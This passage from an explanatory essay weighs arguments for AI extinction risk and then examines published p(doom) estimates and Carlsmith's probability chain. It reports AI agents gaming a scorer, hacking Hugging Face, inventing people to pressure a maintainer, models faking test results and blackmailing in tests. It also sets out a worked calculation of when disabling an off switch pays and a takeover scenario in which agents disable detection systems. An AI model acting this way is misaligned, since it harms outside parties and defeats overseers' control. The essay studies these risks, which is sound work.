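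MIRI gives three reasons such a system might kill people. It might use up what they need to live, make the planet uninhabitable with its waste and heat, or kill them to prevent competition, since people who had built one superintelligence could build another with different goals. Only in the third case would the system kill people deliberately, though the same wrong goals would also cause the deaths in the other two.

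### Planning, research and self-improvement

The best evidence that AI could overtake people at long projects is how quickly it has been catching up. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that models can complete, based on the time a skilled person would need. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) cites METR's finding that this length was doubling every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) then put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. By May 2026, METR was warning that its results were unreliable for tasks longer than 16 hours, about the length that the best models had reached.

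Most of those tasks involve software, and a computer can check the answers, so progress on them is weaker evidence about research in which nobody knows what a right answer looks like. The same caution applies to MIRI's example of the board game Go, in which AI went within a year from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the best. A program can play millions of games of Go in a few days and learn at once who won each, but it can't practise running a country or testing a drug that way.

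Some people expect AI to take over much human work but don't expect superintelligence. Amadori and colleagues call this view the "replacement doctrine". It holds that AI will make research and production much faster but won't end civilization or let one side defeat all others. People who expect something more drastic mostly argue that AI will improve itself in a feedback loop, which the mathematician I. J. Good called an "intelligence explosion".

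How explosive it would be depends on the parts of research that faster thinking can't speed up. Suppose researchers spend 80 days of a 100-day project thinking and 20 waiting for experiments. MIRI imagines a superintelligence that thinks 10,000 times as fast as people. It would finish the thinking in about 12 minutes, but the project would still take 20 days, so research would go only five times as fast. MIRI accepts that experiments would slow such a system down, but argues that it would arrange to wait less, much as the designers of space probes rely on careful planning and cheap simulations because real tests cost so much. If the AI could cut the waiting to one day, the project would go about a hundred times as fast.

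The delays in AI research are mostly waits for chips. AI might design better chips, as Amadori and colleagues note, but someone still has to build the factories. AI could also surpass people more slowly, without an intelligence explosion, so the premise about planning and research does not depend on one. Self-improvement matters more for how much warning people would get.

### Do developers get what they train for?

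To train a model, developers adjust billions of numbers until its output scores well. Nobody can yet reliably tell from those numbers what the model's goals are. According to MIRI, training can go wrong in two ways. Developers may train for the wrong goal, such as making as many paper clips as possible. Or they may choose a good goal and get a system that pursues a different one, which matched the good goal only during training.

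Yudkowsky and Soares support this with an analogy, described in AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* under the heading "You Don't Get What You Train For". Evolution in effect trained humans to pass on their genes. It gave them a taste for sugar and fat, which used to lead them to good food but now leads them to junk food. Humans also invented birth control. The training worked until people had the technology to satisfy their desires in other ways.

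Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded the AI company Mechanize and have a stake in the answer, attack this analogy in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They point out that evolution can change only genes, which contain very little of the information in a brain, whereas training adjusts every connection in an artificial network directly. They therefore compare training with how a person learns. For example, children raised where everyone thinks it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably think so too. This is a good objection. MIRI itself grants that training is much less random than natural selection, so we can learn little from the history of human desires about how often training will miss its target.

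MIRI also argues that an AI's goals are likely to leave no room for people, because most possible goals don't. Barnett and colleagues respond with the example of a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. Most conceivable motives for doing this are not generous, and one is to poison everybody, yet nobody would think the cookies were probably poisoned. They are right that counting possible motives proves very little. But we trust the coworker because we know a great deal about people. We know much less about which goals training tends to produce, and that ignorance doesn't justify either confidence or despair.

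### Blackmail, cheating and human nature

Evidence about real models would be better than either analogy. *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that most AI systems are helpful to most people most of the time. It argues for looking at unusual situations instead, because a system that cares about people and one that only behaves as if it did will usually act alike. Grok called itself "MechaHitler". An early version of Claude Opus 4 schemed and tried to write self-spreading malware. Claude 3.7 Sonnet faked the results of coding tests, and a user reported that it apologized when he caught it and then did the same thing somewhere less obvious.

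Yudkowsky and Soares see these cases as signs of "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues reply that such behaviour is rare, and that it isn't alien because people also cheat, blackmail and flatter, and Hitler was human. Both replies are fair, but a human-like AI would not necessarily be safe. Some humans do terrible things when they have enough power, and the argument only requires an AI's goals to be harmful, whether or not they are alien.

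The most alarming item on the list comes from a hypothetical scenario that Anthropic devised, in which nine out of ten models showed, or at least acted out, a willingness to kill a person rather than accept an update. Anthropic warned against reading too much into its tests, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes. By putting the important facts side by side, the researchers may have created a "Chekhov's gun" effect. A gun on stage suggests that somebody will fire it, and a model that has learned from stories may simply continue the plot. But Claude Opus 4 blackmailed far more often when it wrote that the situation was real, which play-acting alone does not easily explain.

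Anthropic has since reported that a small amount of extra training reduced this kind of misconduct to zero on its test. The training used only conversations in which the model advises users about ethical dilemmas, so the improvement carried over to quite different situations. This is evidence against the view that developers can't influence a model's goals. But the result comes from the company's own test, and a model that passes may still behave badly in a situation the test didn't cover.

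A more general objection is that today's models learn from human writing and may absorb human values from it. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter make this argument more precisely for systems that only imitate people. They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did. A system that took control and then let everyone die would therefore be a very poor imitation of a human. One reader discussing the paper objected that people may have lacked the ability to take over the world, rather than the desire. That weakens the first half of the argument but doesn't affect the claim that few people would accept extinction.

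However, Cohen and Hutter's reassurance applies only to imitators. They think that AI agents which plan over the long term, and whose developers train them to be as competent as possible, might well make extinction likely. Current agents are a mixture of the two, because they first learn to imitate human text and are then trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards them for success at tasks. The first stage may give them something like human values, but the second can reward cheating as much as honest work if the cheating goes unnoticed.

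### Twelve hundred agents and a message board

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how good its models were at hacking. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone on its own puzzle. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstruct what happened from the agents' messages and written reasoning, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research.

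Some of the puzzles were impossible because of a mistake in the test. On 8 July an agent stuck on one of them posted a request for ideas where other agents could see it. Within a few hours more than 50 agents were exchanging messages there. About 1,200 eventually took part and sent over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. One agent became an organizer and handed out hundreds of jobs.

The agents soon found a way to produce the right answers without solving the puzzles. However, they had read a paper about the test and expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained each answer. They started joint projects to fool the program, and some searched data stored by Hugging Face for clues about how it worked. On 11 July about 700 agents joined an attack on the company and got into its internal systems. Most of the agents stopped running the next day, for reasons the investigators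 don't know, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI had not switched on the check the agents expected, so they could have got full marks without the attack by handing in the answers they already had.

The agents seem to have been motivated more by learning how the scorer worked than by stealing solutions, the more obvious motive and the one Cotra says she expected to find in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. They recognized in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. Most joined anyway, because they expected it to help the common project and were generally inclined to help their "peers". *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* records one agent that refused because it judged the activity malicious.

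The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and relied on often unreliable AI tools to read more than a thousand very long records. OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report, though they say it removed nothing else that mattered to their conclusions. They could not question the model most involved, and they did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks an independent investigation should establish this, as well as whether particular rounds of training had encouraged the behaviour.

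### The British tests

Later that month the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new models, had a similar problem. It had run a hacking challenge for AI agents on a simulated network 122 times, using seven models. The institute's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 actions in 10 of those runs in which an agent went beyond its task and targeted real people or organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

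In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. The volunteer who maintained the project had to approve the change, so the agent invented several people to pressure him, but he refused. Scientific American reports that AISI considered this its clearest example of an AI agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm and stopped all the runs within an hour of raising the alarm.

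Ten runs out of 122 is about 8 per cent, but that isn't a reliable estimate of how often AI agents misbehave. Most of the 19 actions came from one agent pursuing one plan. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, and it had not told them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it couldn't succeed within the rules, but in others it broke the rules even though it had everything it needed. AISI is also unsure how far the agents thought the situation was fictional.

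### Breaking rules without wishing harm

Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this conduct "genie behavior". The genie of folklore grants a wish exactly as stated, but in a way nobody would have accepted. In both incidents, the agents were trying to pass a test and treated other people's property and rules as obstacles.

The test that separates killing on purpose from killing as a side effect applies here too, and it shows that neither incident is evidence that AI systems want to hurt anyone. If the attack had left Hugging Face no worse off, the agents would have learned just as much about the scorer, so harming the company was not part of the plan. If the volunteer in the British case had approved the code and come to no harm, that agent's plan would still have worked.

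That is less comforting than it sounds, because the argument from misaligned goals doesn't depend on such a wish. It depends on a system pursuing its goal even when doing so is bad for people, which these agents did on a small scale. They also described the attack as unethical before joining it, which fits Yudkowsky and Soares's earlier prediction that AI systems could know what is right without acting on it. But ignoring a rule against hacking is very different from ignoring the deaths of billions of people, which many human hackers would never do.

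The incidents also give mixed evidence on whether developers can verify a system's goals. The investigators could read the agents' reasoning and work out why they had acted, which would be impossible if models were completely opaque. But they did this after the attack, using over a thousand records and about $400,000 of computing. MIRI warns that a developer who punished bad thoughts during training might teach models to stop writing them down. OpenAI tries to avoid training on the reasoning, a sensible precaution that another company might not take.

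### When resisting shutdown pays

The agents' conduct only partly fits the idea of instrumental goals. They gathered access and information far beyond what OpenAI had given them, because these were useful. But they did not try to keep themselves running. Some volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own runs, because the results would help the others. When Hugging Face shut them out, a few of the remaining agents noted that they had lost access and decided to wait.

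Omohundro's reasoning allows for this, because it treats survival only as a means, so an agent may sacrifice itself if that serves its goal better. It also implies that an agent will accept shutdown when resisting would lower its chance of success. In an invented example, an AI completes its task 90 per cent of the time if it keeps running and never if it is shut down. Its operators shut down one in ten such systems. If it behaves, its chance of success is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent. If it disables the off switch, the operators catch it with probability *c* and shut it down for certain, so its chance is 0.9 × (1 − *c*). At *c* = 50 per cent that is 45 per cent, and at *c* = 1 per cent it is about 89 per cent.

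| Conduct | Chance that the operators catch it | Chance that it completes the task |
|---|---|---|
| Behaves | – | 81 per cent |
| Disables the switch | 50 per cent | 45 per cent |
| Disables the switch | 10 per cent | 81 per cent |
| Disables the switch | 1 per cent | 89 per cent |

A system gains by resisting only if its chance of getting caught is smaller than its chance of an ordinary shutdown, which is 10 per cent here. A skilful system would therefore do best to resist even where a clumsier one with the same goal would do best to behave. This is why MIRI gives so little weight to good behaviour in today's models. It compares testing them to watching someone play a board game to find out what he would do with real power.

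The example also shows that the premise assumes an AI that cares only about its task. If the AI valued honesty or its operators' wishes, it would have a reason not to disable the switch. Developers could try to instil such values or make resistance easier to detect. The more narrowly a system pursues a single result, the better the argument about resources and shutdown applies to it.

### Intelligence without factories or armies

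MIRI compares a superintelligence to a small nation of brilliant scientists who never sleep and who think 10,000 times as fast as we do. It argues that a superintelligence would defeat humanity for the same reason that a modern army would defeat one from the eleventh century. But a modern army has tanks, fuel and ammunition as well as knowledge. A modern general alone in 1050 would have no explosives, despite knowing a great deal about them. He would have to persuade people to dig, smelt and build for him, and they might imprison him instead.

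Computers give an AI some power even without factories. The agents that got into Hugging Face had no bodies or money, yet together they did things that none of them could have done alone. Still, the company shut them out within days, and the British volunteer stopped an agent by saying no. To do without people, an AI would also need to run mines and power stations, which goes far beyond getting into computers.

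The best reply is that people themselves might hand the factories and armies to AI. Cotra describes how this could begin inside an AI company. Agents set up a hidden operation on the company's computers and disable the systems that should detect it. They recruit more capable models as the company develops them. The company delegates more of its work to these models until the agents in effect control it. By then, governments and armies may depend on its products. She thinks agents will probably be able to set up the hidden operation within six months of the report, by early 2027.

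In her view, the July incident was more than halfway from the cheating of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. This is an investigator's impression, and nobody has a way to measure the distance. Her later steps are also less certain than the first. The newer models would have to support the agents over the company, and the staff would have to miss or ignore what was happening for a long time. The July agents were pursuing a good score on a test, a short-lived goal. But some of them were working on projects that would outlast their own runs, so their goals were broader than their instructions.

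AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents* allows for AI systems either destroying humanity suddenly or gradually accumulating power because they are better than people at acquiring it. The gradual route need not involve a fight. An AI that had accumulated enough power might also leave people alive, so an AI takeover would not necessarily cause human extinction.

### Would AI systems check one another?

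Even a very capable AI would probably not be the only one. Other companies and governments would have their own systems with different goals, and these might report or resist an AI that tried to take over. Rival human powers have often prevented each other from ruling the world.

The July incident is a discouraging precedent. OpenAI had meant to keep 1,200 agents apart, but they found one another and cooperated. Over 90 per cent of the agents already active on the message board when the attack began soon joined in. In the British tests, too, one agent left material behind that later agents found and used. One agent refused to join the July attack, which shows that a model can decline, but its refusal didn't stop the others.

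However, these were mostly copies of the same or similar models, and they had similar tasks. Systems from different companies would have less in common. An AI whose job was to watch other AIs, and which was rewarded for catching them, might be a much better guard than one that shared their task. It would still have to be about as capable as the systems it watched, and its developers would have to solve the problem of verifying the guard's goals too.

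### One try or many?

According to Lawfare's review, the book leaves three questions open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would win, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. The last may matter most. Yudkowsky and Soares think engineers will get only one try, because methods tested only on AIs too weak to kill everyone must work the first time on one that is strong enough, when any mistake would be fatal.

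Barnett and colleagues doubt that there is such a sharp line. They say Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to just switch off but nowhere near able to take over the world. They expect AI systems to pass through the same middle ground, where they can do damage that people survive and learn from. Cars and aircraft became safer this way, they argue, and language models became more obedient. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that if you raise dragons, it makes little difference how slowly they grow up. Barnett and colleagues reply that nobody has experience raising dragons, whereas developers have years of experience with AI.

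The weeks before the Hugging Face attack are a small test of this disagreement. On 4 July heavy activity by agents caused a failure in one of OpenAI's internal systems. Staff investigated, dealt with a flaw that had given agents administrator rights, and on 6 July replaced the system with a fresh copy, which erased the messages agents had left there. They restarted the tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents had set up new message boards. OpenAI got another chance because the failure was survivable, as Barnett and colleagues would expect. But its repair addressed a software flaw and did not change the agents' tendency to look for help and for loopholes. If self-improvement made AI much more capable within a few weeks, developers would have very few chances to learn from failures like this.

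### What would count against each premise

Barnett and colleagues' most serious charge is that no observation could prove Yudkowsky and Soares wrong. Bad behaviour by models would confirm the theory, they say, while good behaviour could be explained by saying the models may be waiting for a better opportunity. The charge is fair against anyone who treats good behaviour as evidence of hidden malice. It doesn't apply to the whole argument, because most of the premises predict something that researchers could look for before any AI was strong enough to overpower people.

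| Premise | Evidence by late 2026 | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI will surpass people at planning and research | Growing support on tasks that take people hours; conjecture for science as a whole | Several years without progress on long, open-ended projects, despite much more computing power |
| Developers can't specify or verify the goals | Support from repeated surprises; that the goals of a superintelligence would leave people out is conjecture | Developers predict from a model's internal workings how it will act in new situations, and outsiders confirm that they were right |
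| Resources and continued operation serve most goals | Support for agents that seek more access; much weaker for self-preservation | Capable agents with long tasks regularly leave useful but forbidden resources alone, even when they have no reason to expect detection |
| People stand in the way | Support in small matters, such as a volunteer who refuses a change; none where lives were really at stake | Agents accept refusal and shutdown when this ruins their task and they could have prevented it |
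| A sufficiently capable system could overcome people | Conjecture; people stopped the attempts in July | Defenders go on containing agents easily as the agents improve, while people keep control of the factories and power stations |

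## Turning the routes into a probability

An insurer can estimate that a driver has a 5 per cent chance of an accident this year by counting accidents among thousands of similar drivers. Nobody can estimate the chance of human extinction this way, because it has never happened and can happen only once.

A probability for such an event measures how confident somebody is that it will happen. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent expects it about as much as drawing the only red ball from a bag of ten. People use probabilities this way for elections and court cases. Sometimes good evidence supports them even when the event has no precedent. No asteroid has ever ended a civilization, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out how often a very large one should occur.

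Even guesses about probability have to be consistent with each other. Extinction can't be more likely than existential catastrophe, which includes it, and extinction by 2036 can't be more likely than extinction by 2056. Checking for consistency can expose contradictions, but it doesn't show whose number is right. Ordinary forecasts can also be checked against outcomes, since about one in ten of the events that a good forecaster rates at 10 per cent should happen.

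That check doesn't work for extinction, because nobody will be left to score the forecasts if it happens, and we learn very little if it doesn't. Suppose one forecaster gives extinction a 10 per cent chance in the next decade, another gives it 1 per cent, and we think each equally likely to be right. If humanity survives the decade, which the first thought 90 per cent likely and the second 99 per cent, the chance that the first was right falls only from 50 per cent to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.99), or about 48 per cent.

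### Ten per cent of what?

Hubinger's figure is the best known of those quoted in September 2026, and the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives the outcome and time span it refers to. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, a research scientist at DeepMind, gave their figures in video interviews with Palisade Research, a non-profit. Nanda's figure appears in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. The Czech site SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* covers both men and notes that Palisade admits its interviewees aren't a representative sample.

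Alex Turner, who resigned from Google DeepMind over its contract with the Pentagon, gave the podcaster Liron Shapira a figure of 25% in *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%*. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) repeated older estimates by Hinton, Elon Musk and Amodei, and The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* gives the time span for Hinton's. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reports that Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment at OpenAI and joined its board that month, used words instead of a number.

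| Person | Estimate | Outcome | Time span | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | over 10 per cent | extinction | the next decade | Los Angeles Times |
| Geoffrey Irving | about half | extinction | none given | SMARTmania |
| Neel Nanda | at least 10 per cent | extinction | none given | SMARTmania |
| Alex Turner | 25 per cent | "doom" | none in the headline | Shapira |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10 to 20 per cent | extinction | three decades | The Conversation |
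| Elon Musk | up to 20 per cent | "the risk" | none given | Axios |
| Dario Amodei | 25 per cent | things go "really, really badly" | none given | Axios |
| Paul Christiano | "meaningful risk" | "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" | "the very near term" | Chivers |

Only Hubinger and Hinton give both a clear outcome and a number of years, and even they agree less closely than they seem to, because Hubinger's 10 per cent covers one decade and Hinton's 10 to 20 per cent covers three. If the risk were spread evenly over time, which neither man has to believe, Hinton's estimate would come to between 3.5 and 7 per cent per decade, and Hubinger's would come to 27 per cent over thirty years.

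People also drop or change time spans when they repeat a figure. Axios gives Hinton's figure without a time span. The summary above the Los Angeles Times article describes humanity as at risk "this decade", although Hubinger was writing about the next ten years, so it shortens the period from ten years to little more than three.

How the outcome is defined can matter even more. In AI Impacts' *Interview on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims*, an anonymous alignment researcher puts the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 at 25 per cent, and the chance that it permanently disempowers humanity at 85 per cent. A journalist could report either number as the researcher's p(doom). The "extinction doctrine" that Amadori and colleagues describe covers both outcomes despite its name. Some definitions are broader still and count any future that falls short of humanity's full potential.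 A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that estimates under this wording should be especially high, because people are unlikely to arrange the future perfectly.

Some estimates are also conditional. Turner says that until late 2021 he put doom at 80 to 85 per cent if people developed AGI. If he had thought AGI only 50 per cent likely, his overall figure would have been about 40 per cent. A chart can easily omit this condition, which is one reason Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* warns readers to compare its figures with caution.

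The table leans towards worried people, because those who find the idea silly seldom give a number. One exception is Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who has put the risk below 0.01 per cent. According to Fortune (2026), Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, called the odds "not zero", a description that fits every figure here, including LeCun's.

### Carlsmith's six steps

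Readers can't tell from any of these numbers how the person who gave it arrived at it. The best-known attempt to show the reasoning behind such an estimate is Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith divided one argument into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones had happened.

| What has to be true by 2070 | Chance, given the earlier steps | Chance of getting this far |
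|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI that plans, understands power and beats the best humans at work that brings power | 65 per cent | 65 per cent |
| There are strong incentives to build and use it | 80 per cent | 52 per cent |
| It is much harder to build such AI so that it never seeks power in unintended ways than to build AI that does but still looks attractive to use | 40 per cent | 21 per cent |
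| Some of these systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65 per cent | 14 per cent |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40 per cent | 5.4 per cent |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95 per cent | 5.1 per cent |

Carlsmith called his estimate of about 5 per cent "highly-unstable", and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10 per cent. His original probabilities for the last four steps multiply to 9.9 per cent, so becoming certain of the first two would not have been enough. He must have raised his probability for at least one of the last four.

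Carlsmith's result is often quoted in arguments about extinction, but his chain ends with people losing power, which they might survive. It also leaves out cases where people use AI to kill or an accident starts a war. Estimating the chance of extinction through loss of power requires a seventh step, the chance that everyone then dies. The anonymous researcher's two figures imply about 29 per cent for that step (25 divided by 85), if every extinction also counts as disempowerment. Multiplying Carlsmith's original estimate by that figure would give 1.5 per cent. Combining two people's guesses is not a sound way to make a forecast, but it shows how much the missing step matters.

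Small changes in the answers also make a large difference to the result. If Carlsmith's probabilities for the first five steps had each been ten percentage points higher, he would have got 12 per cent, and if they had been ten points lower, 1.8 per cent. It is hard to imagine evidence that would settle whether the third step deserves 40 per cent or 50. Raising all six answers from 30 per cent to 90 per cent raises the result from 0.07 per cent to 53 per cent, a factor of 729.

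The method's main benefit is that people can see which steps they disagree on and argue about those, which is more useful than arguing about doom in general. Someone who thinks alignment will be easy can put 5 per cent on the third step, keep the other estimates and get an overall probability of 0.6 per cent. A critic who thinks governments would step in after a trillion dollars of damage can lower the estimate for the fifth.

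### Two ways to misjudge a chain

If a story has six steps, and each is 80 per cent likely once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has only a 26 per cent chance of coming true. Yet people who find every step plausible tend to find the ending plausible too. Detailed stories are especially misleading, because each added detail makes the story easier to picture but less likely to happen exactly as told. A reader who accepts each step of Critch and Tsimerman's account of the robot economy may not notice how many separate things must go wrong.

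The opposite mistake is to divide a story into so many steps that any outcome looks unlikely, even one that has happened, such as the Moon landings. If each step has a 90 per cent chance, six steps give a combined probability of 53 per cent, 20 give 12 per cent and 40 give 1.5 per cent. Splitting a 90 per cent step into two equally likely parts should give each part about 95 per cent, but people hesitate to give figures as high as 95 or 99 per cent, so every split lowers the final estimate.

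In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump a 50 per cent chance at each, or about 2 per cent overall, but Trump won. One surprise doesn't prove that 2 per cent was wrong. But a candidate who had already got through four stages was evidently stronger than most people had thought, so his chance at the fifth should have been higher than 50 per cent. Carlsmith's steps raise the same issue. If AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, the precautions people were counting on would have failed, which should make further failures seem more likely.

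A chain also gives too low a figure if it allows only one way of taking a step. An AI that failed to seize a power station might buy one, or persuade the owner to run it. If three independent ways past an obstacle each have a 30 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 66 per cent.

There is no correct number of steps. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) divides nearly the same argument differently, with a separate step for the claim that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use. It is sensible to estimate the probability both as a whole and step by step, because if the two results are far apart, at least one of them is wrong.

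### Adding the routes together

While extra steps lower a probability, extra routes raise it. Take accidents, side effects, killing by people and killing by AI systems, and give each an invented 1 per cent chance of causing extinction. If the four are independent, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.99⁴ = 3.9 per cent

The total is slightly less than 4 per cent, because in some cases more than one route would have led to extinction. Showing that each route is unlikely therefore does not show that the total is equally small.

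But these routes are not independent, because several become more dangerous if AI improves very quickly, companies race each other or governments can't cooperate. These shared causes change the total probability even if each route still has a 1 per cent chance.

| How the four routes are related | Chance that at least one leads to extinction |
|---|---|
| They never overlap | 4.0 per cent |
| They are independent | 3.9 per cent |
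| All need a development with a 20 per cent chance, and each then has a 5 per cent chance | 3.7 per cent |
| All need a development with a 2 per cent chance, and each then has a 50 per cent chance | 1.9 per cent |
| They always occur together | 1.0 per cent |

Shared causes make the total smaller here but also much less stable. In the third row, learning that the shared development had happened would raise the estimate from 3.7 to about 19 per cent, and learning that it never would happen would reduce it to zero. An estimate that depends on such a development can go out of date within months. Preventing the development would also block all four routes.

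The table includes only routes that could each kill everyone on their own. A combination of disasters that would each leave survivors, such as a war followed by a plague, might also cause extinction, so the risk could be above 4 per cent. Nobody has a good way to estimate how much combinations add, but leaving them out amounts to assuming that they add nothing.

There is also no reason to give the four routes the same figure. False alarms and near misses are well documented, but it would be very hard for an accident to kill the last survivors. A superintelligence that had taken control might do that much more easily, but nobody has built one. Equal figures would hide the fact that we understand how an accident could begin, while how a superintelligence would come to take control is mostly conjecture.

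### "Feelings dressed up as numbers"

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore all such estimates. They write in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that forecasters of AI extinction aren't drawing on "any special knowledge, evidence, or models" that would make their hunches more credible than anyone else's.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster who wants to convince a sceptic needs similar past cases, a reliable theory or a record of accurate forecasts, and that nobody has any of these for AI extinction. They do not object in principle to giving probabilities for unique events. People have used animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as past cases, but we cannot learn from these whether anyone can build a superintelligence or control it. Theory can give a probability for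 an asteroid impact because the impact is purely physical, but the future of AI depends on research and politics.

Narayanan and Kapoor's most original argument is about forecasters' track records. They compare two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1 per cent. That forecaster exaggerates a one-in-a-million danger ten-thousandfold. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that reliably showing the other forecaster is better would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and a trillion under another.

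So we can't use a good record to decide whether to believe a forecaster who says 1 per cent or one who says one in a million. The argument is weaker against Hubinger's figure. By the formula in their notes, it would take roughly ten thousand forecasts under the first rule to expose a forecaster who never went below 10 per cent, which is a lot but not absurd. The larger difficulty, at any level of risk, is that somebody who is good at predicting elections may be no good at predicting extinction. In the same way, a good record on elections wouldn't make us believe an expert who announced that aliens were about to land.

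Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published figures are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and in some circles a high p(doom) signals commitment to the cause. Other pressures push estimates down. The reader who commented on *Existential risk from AI survey results* admitted feeling uneasy about giving 65 per cent to outcomes that respected colleagues would probably put at 10. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside reasons for underestimation because they think people who want to restrict others' freedom should carry the burden of proof. This may be a good rule for legislators, but anyone trying to estimate the risk has to consider both kinds of bias.

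The form of a question can greatly change the answer. A comment on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes an experiment in which members of the public gave estimates about a million times lower when asked for odds instead of percentages. A drop of that size would turn 5 per cent into one in 20 million. Specialists' estimates may depend less on the format, but Axios notes that inside an AI company "10 per cent" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. People may write it to mean that they don't know and are worried.

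### The number that nobody states

Someone who refuses to give a number still has to judge the risk. As Carlsmith puts it, our actions often express "bets" about the future even without explicit forecasts. A government that lets companies build ever more capable AI without restrictions is acting as if the danger were acceptable. If it never states its estimate of that danger, nobody can argue that the estimate is too low.

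Narayanan and Kapoor make this kind of bet themselves when they advise governments not to restrict AI development, arguing that restrictions are "likely to increase x-risk" (existential risk). A reader replied under the essay that this claim is uncertain too, since if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident about what would increase it.

The reply is right, but it doesn't make anyone's estimate more accurate. We also can't infer a precise estimate from what a government does. A government might do nothing because it thinks the risk is tiny, or because it thinks the risk is large but its own laws would be useless.

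Narayanan and Kapoor also avoid much of the problem by preferring policies that help whether the risk is large or negligible. A law requiring AI companies to report serious accidents might be one, and people wouldn't have to agree on p(doom) to support it. This method can't settle whether to stop developing more capable AI, because stopping would be a huge sacrifice if the risk were negligible and might be necessary if it were high. Deciding that question either way requires some view of how large the risk is.

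### What a range can support

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, was once asked how likely human extinction would be within a year of something like human-level AI. He answered "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate, according to *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, from If Anyone Builds It. His range excludes probabilities near zero and near 100%, though it is wide enough to look like an evasion.

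Carlsmith's chain can help test extreme estimates. His six steps would have to average 99.8 per cent each to give a total of 99 per cent, and 10 per cent each to give one in a million. By late 2026 the first two steps look very likely, since companies are competing to sell AI agents that do more and more skilled work. If each of those two gets 95 per cent, the other four must average about 3 per cent for the total to be one in a million. The evidence on AI systems' goals is too mixed to justify that much confidence on either side.

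Low estimates are easier to defend for extinction. If the same four steps averaged 10 per cent each, and only one permanent loss of power in a hundred ended with everyone dead, the probability of extinction would be one in a million. The difficulty of killing everyone is a good reason to put extinction well below existential catastrophe. People who accept all the evidence about the routes could reasonably put extinction this century at a small fraction of 1 per cent or at more than 10 per cent, but nobody knows enough to be nearly certain either way.

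A single figure hides this uncertainty and can misstate it. Two people might both think the true risk is equally likely to be 0.01, 0.1, 1 or 10 per cent. One reports the average, 2.8 per cent. The other reports the midpoint on a scale where each step is ten times the last, which is about 0.3 per cent. A newspaper would present them as disagreeing about ninefold, even though their beliefs are the same.

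A single figure also includes an unstated forecast of how people will respond to the danger. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay noted that we can estimate the risk from an asteroid as if nobody tried to deflect it, but AI has no such baseline, because companies try to make their systems controllable as part of making them useful. A forecaster who says 10 per cent might think the risk is 19 per cent if companies race and 1 per cent if governments slow them down, and consider both scenarios equally likely. A government would learn much more from those two numbers than from their average.

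## Deciding whose judgement to trust

Most people can't check for themselves whether training will give an AI dangerous goals, and the people who can check disagree. The philosopher Alvin Goldman, in *Experts* (2001), asks whether a layperson caught between two experts can only trust one of them blindly. He thinks there is sometimes a better way, and lists five kinds of evidence that might help:

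- the arguments the experts give for their own view and against their rival's
- agreement from other experts
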